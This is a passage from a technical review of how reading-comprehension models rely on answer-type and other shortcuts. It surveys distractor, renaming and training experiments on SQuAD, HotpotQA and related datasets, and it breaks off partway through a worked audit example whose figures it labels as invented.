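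Type matching alone cannot explain the original answer, since the passage already had two candidates of the right type and the model chose the correct one. The new sentence adds a third candidate, but it also repeats "quarterback" and "Bowl" from the question, and it has 37 and XXXIV where the question has 38 and XXXIII. Context/type matching would select Jeff Dean, but so would a program that first found the sentence most like the question and only then considered answer type. The fall in F1 therefore combines the effects of answer type and similarity to the question.

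Some of Jia and Liang's analysis suggests that much of the distractors' effect came from the words copied from the question. The fake answer is meant to have the right type whether the question is long or short, but changing one word of a short question can remove most of the overlap between the question and the distractor. The distractors caused errors much less often on short questions. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right after the distractor was added, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it newly got wrong. Answer type also played no visible part in one failure, where the question was how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence was about Tanzania curbing corruption, and the model answered "corruption".

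Two further experiments by Jia and Liang show that these readers also failed easily for other reasons. They searched for ten-word strings, grammatical or not, that would lower a given model's score most. When the search could use words from the question, the average F1 of the four readers fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When it could use only the thousand most frequent English words, with no deliberate copying from the question and no planted answer, F1 still fell to 46.1.

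Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on passages with unedited AddSent sentences, which raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and changed the set of fake answers, using "Charles Babbage" for people, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to avoid answers from the last sentence and a few particular names.

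AddSent does not include distractors with only one of the two cues, either words copied from the question or an answer of the right type. So although it is strong evidence that reading-comprehension models from 2016 and 2017 relied on shallow cues, it is weak evidence about which cue they used.

### Choosing answers by the names in the question

A later defence against AddSent gives a better idea of what the readers were missing. In *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021) reordered the ten spans that a trained model rated highest. For each span, the program tags the names in its sentence and counts how many words in those names also occur in names in the question. The program chooses the span with the highest count, and ties keep the model's order. In the television example, a span from a sentence about ABC would rank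 above one from the sentence about NBC.

| Reader | Clean passages (F1) | Passages with an AddSent distractor (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.4 | 40.9 |
| BERT + reranking | 80.2 | 61.2 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 |
| BiDAF + reranking | 72.3 | 45.4 |

(These AddSent scores are lower than Jia and Liang's because they leave out questions for which AddSent produced no distractor.)

Two defences that changed how the models were built or trained gained less than 2 points each on the same data, while reranking gained 20 to 24. The reranker ignores answer type, so the gain can't come from better type matching. Many of the errors on AddSent must instead have occurred because the models failed to detect that a name in the question had changed. Majumder and colleagues conclude that AddSent may not be a good measure of robustness, because it is so easy to defeat by counting names.

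Reranking lowered BERT's score on clean passages by 9 points, because a wrong sentence can easily share more names with the question than the right one does. It also cannot help when two candidates are in the same sentence, because it counts shared names over the whole sentence. In one passage, for example, a sentence gives a church's membership as 7.9 million in the United States and 3.5 million overseas. Both figures get the same count, so reranking cannot pick out the American one when a question asks for it.

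The same work includes a test that comes closer to isolating answer type. It uses fixed strings of near-nonsense that other researchers had built to attack BiDAF, one for each of several question words. The string for "when" questions contains "january 2014" but almost nothing that would match the content of a particular question. With that string in the passage, BiDAF still scored 80.1 F1 on "when" questions, and with a similar string containing "donald trump" it scored 74.4 on "who" questions. Majumder and colleagues don't give its scores on the same questions without the strings, and BiDAF probably does better than average on dates anyway. But F1 can't exceed 100, so the strings can't have caused losses as large as AddSent's. A rival answer of the right type seems to have done far less harm when the words around it did not resemble the question, although nonsense may also be easier for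 a model to ignore than a proper sentence.

### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 leaves the passage unchanged and adds questions that it does not answer, so every candidate answer in the passage is wrong. Workers wrote these questions about people and things mentioned in the paragraph. To counter type matching, Rajpurkar and colleagues required the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the expected type. If a paragraph mentions no companies, a program can tell that "What company was founded in 1992?" has no answer without understanding the text. Earlier collections of unanswerable questions often had this flaw. In one program-generated collection, 65% of the unanswerable examples lacked a plausible answer.

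One paragraph, for example, mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the Act's name looks like an answer.

The change made the dataset much harder for systems of the time. The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where leaving every answer blank scores 48.9. Human F1 fell from 91.2 to 89.5. The hand-written unanswerable questions were also harder than automatically generated ones. The same system scored 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, compared with 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from other paragraphs of the same article and 89.6 when a program made them by swapping names, numbers and antonyms.

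A program that always returns a span of the right type can therefore get at most about half the marks. But the answerable half are still ordinary SQuAD questions, so any that were type-unique remain so.

When the tested systems answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the planted answer 49% to 55% of the time. People who made the same mistake gave it 46% of the time. As with FastQA's errors, the type of the wrong answers is therefore weak evidence about how the systems read, including whether they rely on type matching.

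The new questions introduced a cue that models can learn, because writers often made a question unanswerable simply by adding "never" or "not". Sen and Saffari found that 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never", compared with 33% of all training questions. In the four other datasets they examined, the shares for "n't" and "never" ranged from 6% to 48%.

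Sen and Saffari then negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and kept the original answers in the key. A model that ignores the negation should keep most of its score, as BERT did on Natural Questions (73.5 before, 68.9 after) and NewsQA (60.1 before, 52.3 after). On SQuAD 2.0, however, BERT fell from 75.6 to 2.0. The 2.0 presumably covers only answerable questions, since blank answers would have earned about 50 points on the full set. A model that understood negation would also stop giving the original answer, so the test alone doesn't show whether BERT understood it or had learned to treat it as a cue that a question has no answer. The skew in the training questions makes the cue likelier, which is also how Sen and Saffari read the result.

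However, the cue can't account for much of any score. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 unanswerable questions by hand and found that only 9% relied on negation, compared with 21% on swapped names, numbers or dates and 20% on antonyms. Negation therefore affects roughly one development question in twenty.

### Questions meant to need two paragraphs

Each question in the HotpotQA dataset is meant to require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. The reader receives these two paragraphs along with eight others that share words with the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can find the answer there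 without using the paragraph about the reserve.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how often such shortcuts work. Their version of BERT processed each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from two, and answered from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain an answer. It scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. People could take shortcuts too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, they scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.

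Min and colleagues sorted 100 of these linking questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had a shortcut because the eight extra paragraphs were weak distractors, usually containing nothing of the right type. Of the rest, 26 could be answered from part of the question, 8 were simple questions about one paragraph, and 4 had faulty answers. The 35% is one of the clearest published estimates of how often type reveals the answer, but these types are narrower than the ones a tagger assigns. In one case, the clue is that only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, but an ordinary tagger would have labelled her a person, like dozens of others.

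They then tried to fix the dataset by choosing stronger distractor paragraphs. From 50 search results per question, they took the eight that their own reading model scored as most likely to contain the answer. In another version, they also required the distractors to match the entity type of the paragraphs needed to answer the question.

| Extra paragraphs | Ordinary training (F1) | Trained on tempting paragraphs (F1) |
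|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's own | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| The eight most tempting | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| The eight most tempting of matching type | 40.7 | 58.4 |

Matching the type lowered the score by another 6.1 points, which is about the closest estimate in this literature of the effect of the type cue alone. Some of that drop may come from a larger pool of paragraphs, because the filtered set presumably drew on more search results. If the filter had only removed paragraphs from the same 50, the distractors would have been weaker and the reader should have scored higher.

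Retraining shrank the gap to 1.7 points and brought the score back to 58.4. The reader still could not connect two paragraphs, so it must have learned other ways to choose an answer within a single paragraph. Min and colleagues concluded that finding a small set of paragraphs that forces a reader to combine evidence was still an open problem.

### Renaming the answer

Replacing a name, unlike adding one, leaves the number of candidates unchanged, so it tests what a model knows or assumes about particular names. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) took answers that were persons, organisations, or places such as cities and countries, and replaced the answer's name throughout the passage and question. The new name was another answer from the test set, a real name from a database, or a string of random letters such as "Uqlcs".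 The table gives BERT's exact match.

| Dataset | Original name | Another answer's name | Database name | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT lost very little on SQuAD and Natural Questions when names were replaced, so memory of particular names cannot explain much of its score there. Such memory explains a good deal of its score on TriviaQA and SearchQA. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because the builders of those two datasets automatically paired questions with passages containing the answer string. Some passages therefore don't support the answer, and a model trained on them learns which names tend to be right. When the replacement names came from a database, about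 20 of the 23 points that BERT lost on TriviaQA came from answers that shared no word with the right one, so few of the losses came from marking the wrong boundaries around the right name.

Random letters can also hide a name's type. "Anna" looks like a person's name and "Bergen" like a place name, but "Uqlcs" could be either. Yan and colleagues trained a tagger on SQuAD passages and found that random letters cut its accuracy on place names from 84.4% to 27.6%, and on persons from 75.6% to 60.0%. BERT's exact match on SQuAD fell by only 4.3 points across all three kinds of name, so its performance there didn't depend much on recognising a name's type from its spelling. BERT could still have inferred the type from the neighbouring words, or simply picked a capitalised word in the right place.

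The renamed passages stay true to the structure of the originals but lose their truth about the world, and a model may then prefer what it remembers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, studied this directly. In a passage about the First World War, they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan, then asked whom it fought. They kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and compared how often it now gave the old answer (*p*ₒ) and the new one (*p*ₛ):

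memorisation ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

The ratio could be high for T5, which writes its answers freely, especially on questions from its training data. It was close to zero for a RoBERTa model that had to copy a span, as expected, since the old answer was no longer in the passage. As with the names that Ju and colleagues replaced, answering "Taiwan" shows only that the model used the passage, because it may just have picked a country near the words "declared war".

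RoBERTa also gave some third answer at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA, which it had not trained on. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these answers and classed 65% as unrelated spans from the passage. Some of the problem is in the edits. People found the inserted answer in 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% for the originals. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* notes that substitutes of the same broad type are sometimes unreasonable. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the edited text says that there are "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States. Asked for the number of farmers, the model gave the 757,900 agricultural workers mentioned nearby, which is a more suitable type of answer and one that many people would also have chosen.

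Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with ones of a different type, for instance by having the United Nations guard the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. The effect on T5 was largest when a name replaced a date or number. On questions with familiar answers, T5 then chose the old answer over the new one at least 83% of the time. So T5 did use the expected type, at least to reject an absurd candidate. That is sensible, and it doesn't show that type was enough for T5 to choose among plausible candidates.

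### Edited passages and recent language models

No published test of a recent large language model appears to isolate the effect of answer type. Several come close, but they either change the type and the wording together or change names without changing their types.

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 on HotpotQA. They changed a detail of the question, replacing names with invented ones of the same type, and had GPT-4 write two fake paragraphs that answer the altered question. For a question about the capacity of the arena where a hockey team played its home games, the fake paragraphs describe where it held its playoff games and give that arena's capacity. Both answers are numbers of seats, and only the word "home" in the question distinguishes the right one. Adding the fake paragraphs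 lowered F1 by up to 45% in relative terms, though people in a small user study had no difficulty finding the right answer. The paper also reports that the models were mostly unaffected by misleading word overlap on its own, unlike the question-answering models of 2017. Because the fake paragraphs copy the whole chain of reasoning as well as the answer type, the 45% drop does not isolate the effect of type matching.

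The distracting paragraphs already in HotpotQA can also lower scores. *Bactrainus* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The 70B model scored higher when given only the relevant sentences, but it kept a smaller share of that score when all the distracting paragraphs were present. The test did not vary the types of the candidate answers.

Renaming is now a common way to separate reading from memory. *WHODUNIT* (2025) swaps the names of characters in mystery stories, and *NeoQA* (2025) uses invented news events whose names have no match on Wikipedia. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), replacing character names in 508 questions lowered the scores of three large models and a smaller base model by between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, but the questions were multiple-choice and did not involve copying spans.

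The most relevant renaming test is by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, because it reports extractive questions separately. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced every name, date and number with an invented one of the same type, under rules that kept sums and timelines consistent. Each of the 1,200 questions has ten such versions. Changes in accuracy for three of the nine models show the pattern:

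| Model | Extractive, answer changed (points) | Extractive, answer unchanged (points) | Reasoning, answer changed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −9.3 | −1.6 | −8.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −6.0 | −0.3 | −7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −2.2 | −7.0 |

Performance fell about as much on questions that only required finding a stated fact as on questions that required reasoning, and it fell little when the answer stayed the same. Tighidet and colleagues found that the models rarely gave the old factual answer, so most errors did not come from simply recalling it. A model that only matched answer types would do equally well after the replacement, because each invented name has the same type as the name it replaced and the passage has just as many other names of that type. The losses therefore show that these models are sensitive to something besides type, but they don't show how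 much the models also use type.

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested models with many wrong candidates of the same type as the answer. They gave the models 300 short records, one of which answered a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", and varied the other 299.

| Other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Castles as rivals? |
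|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% | no |
| Same fictional world, other kinds of fact | 100% | 100% | no |
| Castles of other characters, same wording | 88.9% | 96.7% | yes |
| Castles of characters with the same surname, same wording | 100% | 98.3% | yes |

Accuracy fell only when the other records contained castles, but type matching may not be the cause, because those records also copied the wording of the right one. Claude made no errors when the rival owners shared a surname, although that condition had just as many castles. With samples this small, the difference between Claude's 4 wrong answers out of 36 (88.9% accuracy) and 0 out of 32 could easily be chance. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

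An experiment in the appendix comes closest to testing whether a model relies on answer type. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among up to 100 other sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to find it. When the other sentences contained codes in the same format with a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%. With 100 such sentences, a model that chose by type alone would have been right about 1% of the time.

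When the other sentences differed from the right one only in the number, accuracy fell almost to zero. Nothing in the text then marked one code as the right one, so the low accuracy is not evidence of bad reading. With one, two and ten such sentences, the model was right 67%, 33% and 13% of the time, while guessing would give 50%, 33% and 9%. The model's 100% score with labelled codes is more informative because it rules out type matching alone for this model on this task, but a program that looked for a code next to the word "secret" would have scored the same.

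## Training experiments on which cues models learn

To find out how a model comes to depend on a cue, and whether different training would prevent this, researchers control how many of the training questions a shortcut can solve, then test the model on questions where the shortcut fails. Editing a passage can show only that a trained model depends on the cue.

### Training on questions that three cues can solve

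Shinoda and colleagues compared type matching with position and word matching on questions from SQuAD 1.1 and Natural Questions. A question counts as solvable by position if the answer is in the first sentence of the passage, by word matching if the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and by type matching if the question is type-unique. They excluded questions whose answers are not entities.

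In the weaving-school passage, position and type matching both solve "When did the school open?", but word matching fails because the words "the school" occur together only in the second sentence. Only word matching solves "Where did the school move?", since position fails because Oslo is in the second sentence, and type matching fails because Bergen is also a place. These rules put the same questions in each group every time because, unlike a partial-input test, they don't depend on which questions a model gets right.

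Shinoda and colleagues then trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that could be answered using any one of the three cues, so nothing in the training data favoured one cue over another. They tested the models on questions where only one of the cues worked. On both datasets, both models scored highest on the questions where only position worked, and most of that lead appeared within the first several hundred training steps.

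If only type matching solves a question, the answer is outside the first sentence, so a model that has learned to look in the first sentence will get the question wrong even if it has also learned to match types. The result therefore shows that models tend to follow position when the two cues conflict. It doesn't show that models trained on all of SQuAD rely mainly on position, because answers in the full dataset are often in later sentences, which makes position a less reliable cue.

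The models also did better on questions that only type matching or only word matching solves than on questions that none of the three solves. Shinoda and colleagues plausibly infer that the models had learned a mixture of cues, but a question with only one candidate of the right type may also be easier for a model that relies partly on understanding the passage.

### Measuring how easily a model learns each cue

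Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length to measure how easily a model learns from each cue. The measure is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the answers to a receiver who already has the questions and passages. The sender transmits the answers in batches, and after each batch, both train identical models on all the answers sent so far and use them to predict the next batch. An answer that the model gives a probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so an answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The total is low if the model learns to predict the answers after seeing only a few of them.

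They calculated this total for sets of questions that only one cue solves, using 1,400 questions per set from SQuAD and 4,000 from Natural Questions. The table gives the averages of five runs, in kilobits (thousands of bits). The totals for the two datasets are not comparable because their sets differ in size.

| The only cue that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
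|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Type matching was never the easiest cue for BERT or RoBERTa to learn from. On SQuAD, BERT needed 24% more bits for the type-matching questions than for the position questions, while RoBERTa learned most easily from word matching, followed by position. On Natural Questions, position was by far the easiest cue for both models. Type matching was slightly easier than word matching there, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

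This is somewhat surprising, because type matching gives the exact answer on its questions, while the other two cues only narrow the search to a sentence. Answer length probably doesn't explain the result, since all three sets contain only entity answers. But the method measures how hard a whole set of questions is to learn, not just the cue that defines it, so the type-matching questions could be harder for other reasons, for instance because their answers are never in the sentence most similar to the question.

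Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models learn position readily because a model using it is in a flatter and deeper region of the error surface, where small changes to its weights increase the error only slightly. Their evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of plots along two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

If a model learns a shortcut because it works on most training questions, adding questions on which the shortcut fails should make the model rely on it less. Shinoda and colleagues tested this by training BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varying the share of such counterexamples from 0% to 100%, separately for each cue. For every cue, BERT trained without counterexamples did much better on questions the cue could solve than on the others.

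For position, the two scores became equal when 70% of the training questions were counterexamples. With a larger share of counterexamples, BERT got worse at finding answers in the first sentence. For type matching, BERT scored higher on type-unique questions at almost every proportion of counterexamples, and word matching gave the same result. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that adding counterexamples is not enough for these two cues, and that the training method may also need to change.

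One possible explanation is that type matching is hard to train away, so BERT keeps using it even when it often fails in training. Another is that questions with several candidates of the same type are harder, in which case a model that never used the shortcut would also score lower on them, as a person might.

The experiment can only partly separate these explanations. The test questions stay the same as the training mix changes, so any change in the gap must come from training. But a gap that remains could have either cause. Determining which would require human scores on both groups, or pairs of questions that differ only in the number of candidate answers.

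There is also reason to expect a lasting gap for type matching but not for position. Training on counterexamples to position makes a model look outside the first sentence, which lowers its score on questions whose answers are there. Counterexamples to type matching are questions with several candidates of the right type, one of which is the answer. From these, the model learns that type is not enough, but it never learns to choose a span of the wrong type. The expected type therefore still leads to the answer on a type-unique question, however many counterexamples the model has seen. This makes the difficulty interpretation more likely and equal scores a poor target for this cue.

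### The same question with and without rival candidates

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) came closer to the comparison needed. They made pairs from SQuAD with the same question and answer but different passages, one of which had no rival candidate answers.

The researchers kept questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", and dropped any whose answer sentence contained another entity of the expected type. To weaken word matching, they reworded each question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept a reworded question only if no more than a quarter of its content words appeared in the answer sentence. They then made a hard and an easy version of each example. The hard version uses the original passage. For the easy version, they deleted all sentences containing an entity of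 the expected type, except the answer sentence. This gave 6,306 pairs for training and 766 for testing.

In one pair, the question is when Martin Luther graduated. The full passage gives the year he entered university and the year he received his master's degree, so the reader has to connect "graduate" with the degree. The shortened passage gives only the year of the degree.

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF on mixtures of the two versions. When all the training questions were hard, it scored 69 F1 on the hard test questions. When 90% were easy, it scored 55, while its score on the easy test questions changed little. BERT's score on hard questions also fell as the share of easy ones rose. This is the best evidence that training on type-unique questions makes a model worse at choosing between candidates of the same type, because every mixture used the same underlying questions.

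The comparison is still flawed because deleting sentences also shortens the passage, which removes wrong answers of every type, along with words that might mislead the model. A fairer control would have deleted the same number of sentences but kept every candidate of the same type as the correct answer.

The results also help with the problem that Shinoda and colleagues' experiment left open. When 10% of the training questions were easy, the gap between BiDAF's scores on the easy and hard versions peaked at 27 points and then fell to 24. When 90% were easy, the gap was about 30 points (roughly 85 against 55). Most of the gap remained even when hard questions dominated the training data, which suggests that much of it comes from the difficulty of the hard versions.

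### Whether models learn the shortcut first

Lai and colleagues argue that models learn shortcuts early in training and are then less likely to learn anything harder. In their mixed training runs, BiDAF's score on easy questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps, and the gap between easy and hard questions widened. They suggest that once a model can answer most of its training questions with the shortcut, the few it still gets wrong have too little influence on training to push it towards a better method.

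They also trained BERT on each version separately. It reached 90 F1 on the easy training questions after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. To imitate a smaller model, they then blocked some of the 768 units in BERT's last layer. BERT reached 91 F1 with 96 units on the easy questions, but needed 384 on the hard ones. For example, when the question was where the president of Brazil lives, BERT trained on easy versions found the only place name with 48 units, while BERT trained on hard versions chose the wrong place until it had all its units.

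These numbers show that the easy questions take less training and less capacity to learn. The numbers are weaker evidence that BERT learns to match answer types before it learns to read, because a model that is gradually learning to read would also improve faster on questions with fewer plausible wrong answers.

### How many real training questions have the shortcut

Hand annotation by Sugawara and colleagues suggested that about 21% of SQuAD questions have a single candidate answer, far below the 90% of type-unique questions in the training set used here. Ordinary SQuAD training therefore probably causes a much smaller drop than the 14 points BiDAF lost.

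In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) measured something similar by training models on incomplete questions. One model received only the question word with each passage, and another received no question. Each model trained on half the data and answered the other half. Because the models were both trained and tested on incomplete questions, they avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs that affected earlier partial-input tests.

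| Dataset | Correct with question word only (%) | Correct with no question (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 8.6 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 2.8 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 9.0 |

A model without any question got 38.5% on Natural Questions, so the 47.5% should not be read as the rate of type matching. The question word added 8 to 9 points on four of the datasets and about 3 on TriviaQA. These differences measure the question word's contribution better than the raw scores do, but they miss cases such as "what year", where the type depends on the next word.

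### The limits of balancing a dataset

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that too little balancing leaves some misleading patterns in a dataset, while too much removes what a model should learn. Their example is a tiny sentiment dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the word pairs, and if it treats "very good" as always positive, it will misjudge "not very good".

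If every pair of words also appeared equally often with both labels, there would be nothing left to learn from this dataset, because its correct rule depends on pairs. Balancing longer and longer combinations eventually removes all useful information from any dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the misleading patterns but keep the useful ones.

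Their argument doesn't rule out removing one known cue, and they accept that balancing can reduce some misleading patterns. For answer type, a dataset builder could ensure that every passage has at least two candidates of the expected type. A model could then combine type with nearby words, as in context/type matching, and balancing that combination would require another round of changes. Breaking the link between question words and answer types would make no sense, because someone who asks "who" usually wants a person.

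Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that all such patterns should be removed, since people rely on reasonable default assumptions when a text leaves something out. They suggest training on richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm, letting models decline to answer, and replacing large training sets with a few examples or none. The last suggestion may not be enough to prevent answer-type shortcuts, because T0, which was never trained on SQuAD, had the largest entity gap of the models that Mikula and colleagues tested.

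### Ensembles that discount a biased model

Another approach keeps the training data but changes what the model learns from it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed several such methods, including LearnedMixin, which removed the entity gap when Mikula and colleagues tried it. All of them train the main model alongside a biased model that can use only the unwanted cue. The simplest multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to add up to 1. For testing, Clark and colleagues use the main model alone.

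Suppose there are two possible answers and the biased model gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The main model can stay at 0.5 for each and the combined probability is still 0.9, so training does little to teach it the cue. If the biased model gives the right answer only 0.1, the main model must give it almost 0.99 for the combined probability to reach 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from questions on which the cue fails.

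LearnedMixin also learns how much weight to give the biased model on each question, and the most successful version adds a penalty that keeps this weight from falling to zero. Clark and colleagues tested this version with a modified BiDAF on SQuAD passages with AddSent distractors and on two versions of TriviaQA. In one TriviaQA version, the training set had no questions about places and the test set had only those. The other version did the same with questions about people. The SQuAD scores are F1 and the TriviaQA scores are exact match.

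| Test | What the biased model used | Ordinary training | With the ensemble | Change on the usual test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | words shared by question and sentence | 42.5 | 51.8 | −4.7 |
| TriviaQA, places | entity tags in the passage | 41.2 | 47.8 | −1.5 |
| TriviaQA, people | entity tags in the passage | 39.7 | 44.4 | −0.4 |

The gains are probably somewhat too high, because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test questions.

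The AddSent experiments addressed word overlap. In the TriviaQA experiments, the biased model saw the entity tags in the passage but not the question, so it could learn which types are common answers but not how to match an answer's type to the question. A model trained without questions about people may learn to avoid names of people, and the ensemble counteracts that tendency. A model that matched types perfectly would do well on this test, so some of the gain could come from better type matching.

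Wu and colleagues did address the question word directly. They trained four models: two saw incomplete questions, one saw only the sentence most similar to the question, and one was a small, simple network. They then reduced the influence of a training question only if all four models could answer it, as they could for 3.4% of SQuAD questions and 23.2% of those in Natural Questions. When they trained BERT this way on Natural Questions, its exact match rose from 63.7 to 65.0 on that dataset, and from 34.0 to 36.4 on average across six datasets it hadn't been trained on. After training on TriviaQA, the average on unfamiliar datasets rose by only 0.8 points. The question word was one of four cues, and the method also trained BERT to imitate another model's predictions, so the results don't show that less type matching caused the gains.

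### Questions written to defeat a model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to find questions that a model gets wrong, instead of correcting for known cues. Workers read a SQuAD paragraph, wrote a question, marked the answer and saw the model's attempt. They rewrote the question until the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, collecting 12,000 questions for each.

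The workers saw on-screen advice to avoid words from the paragraph, but nobody told them to avoid type matching. Even so, their answers included fewer dates, names and numbers than SQuAD's, and more verb phrases and common noun phrases. Bartolo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were good at matching answer types. This evidence is only indirect, because dates and names are also short and easy to mark exactly. Answers to the questions written against RoBERTa averaged 3.2 words, compared with 2.6 in SQuAD.

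The stronger models benefited from training on the new questions. Training BERT on 10,000 questions written to defeat it, instead of 10,000 SQuAD questions, raised its F1 on such questions from 27.3 to 47.9 but lowered its SQuAD score from 82.7 to 75.7. This drop disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the new questions to the full SQuAD training set. BiDAF gained almost nothing from training on questions written to defeat it.

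These results show that a model can learn patterns in the harder questions, but they don't show whether it learned to rely less on type. The best evidence that it did comes from Mikula and colleagues, who found no entity gap in RoBERTa-Large after training it on AdversarialQA, the published version of these questions. Since Bartolo and colleagues didn't control the number of same-type candidates, the change could also come from the longer answers, the rewording or the extra reasoning the questions require.

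### Counterfactual edits at test time

All these remedies require training, which is often impractical with a large language model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) instead edit the input after training, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They make a copy of the input for each possible value of the shortcut, run the model on every copy and take a weighted average of its predictions.

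In one test, six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each problem came with a remark from the user, who thought the solution was right or wrong, or was unsure. On a test set where these remarks were usually misleading, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time. Averaging their predictions equally over all three remarks raised this to 61%. In the other test, the models judged whether short biographies described lawyers or paralegals, and edits to the biographies changed the person's gender.

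Matton and colleagues did not test answer type, and their method would be hard to apply to it. The method requires an edit that changes the shortcut without changing anything relevant to the answer. Removing a user's opinion meets this requirement, but changing "who" to "when" does not, because it asks a different question. An editor could instead add or remove rival names in the passage, but the model would still need the expected type to answer correctly. Averaging over such edits might make the model's answers more stable without showing whether it had used anything beyond type and nearby words.

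## How to audit a benchmark, with a worked example

An audit for type matching has three steps: counting the questions where the shortcut is available, comparing the model's scores with and without those questions, and editing passages to see whether the model relies on the shortcut. The example below uses made-up figures throughout. Its dataset has 1,000 questions, and its model answers 900 of them correctly.

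### Step 1: count the candidates

The auditor runs a tagger over every passage, checks whether it marks the answer as an entity, and counts the distinct entities of the answer's type in the passage. Different forms of one name, such as "Holm" and "Anna Holm", should count once. In the invented dataset, the tagger marks 540 of the answers as entities.

| Candidates of the answer's type | Questions | Chance of guessing right | Expected right guesses |
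|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 200 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 4 | 160 | 1/4 | 40 |
| Answer not tagged | 460 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 320 |

Guessing at random among the candidates of the expected type would therefore score 32%. More than half of that score comes from the 180 type-unique questions.

### Step 2: compare the scores

The model answers 171 of the 180 type-unique questions correctly (95.0%) and 729 of the other 820 (88.9%). Dropping the type-unique questions lowers its score by only 1.1 points, from 90.0% to 88.9%.

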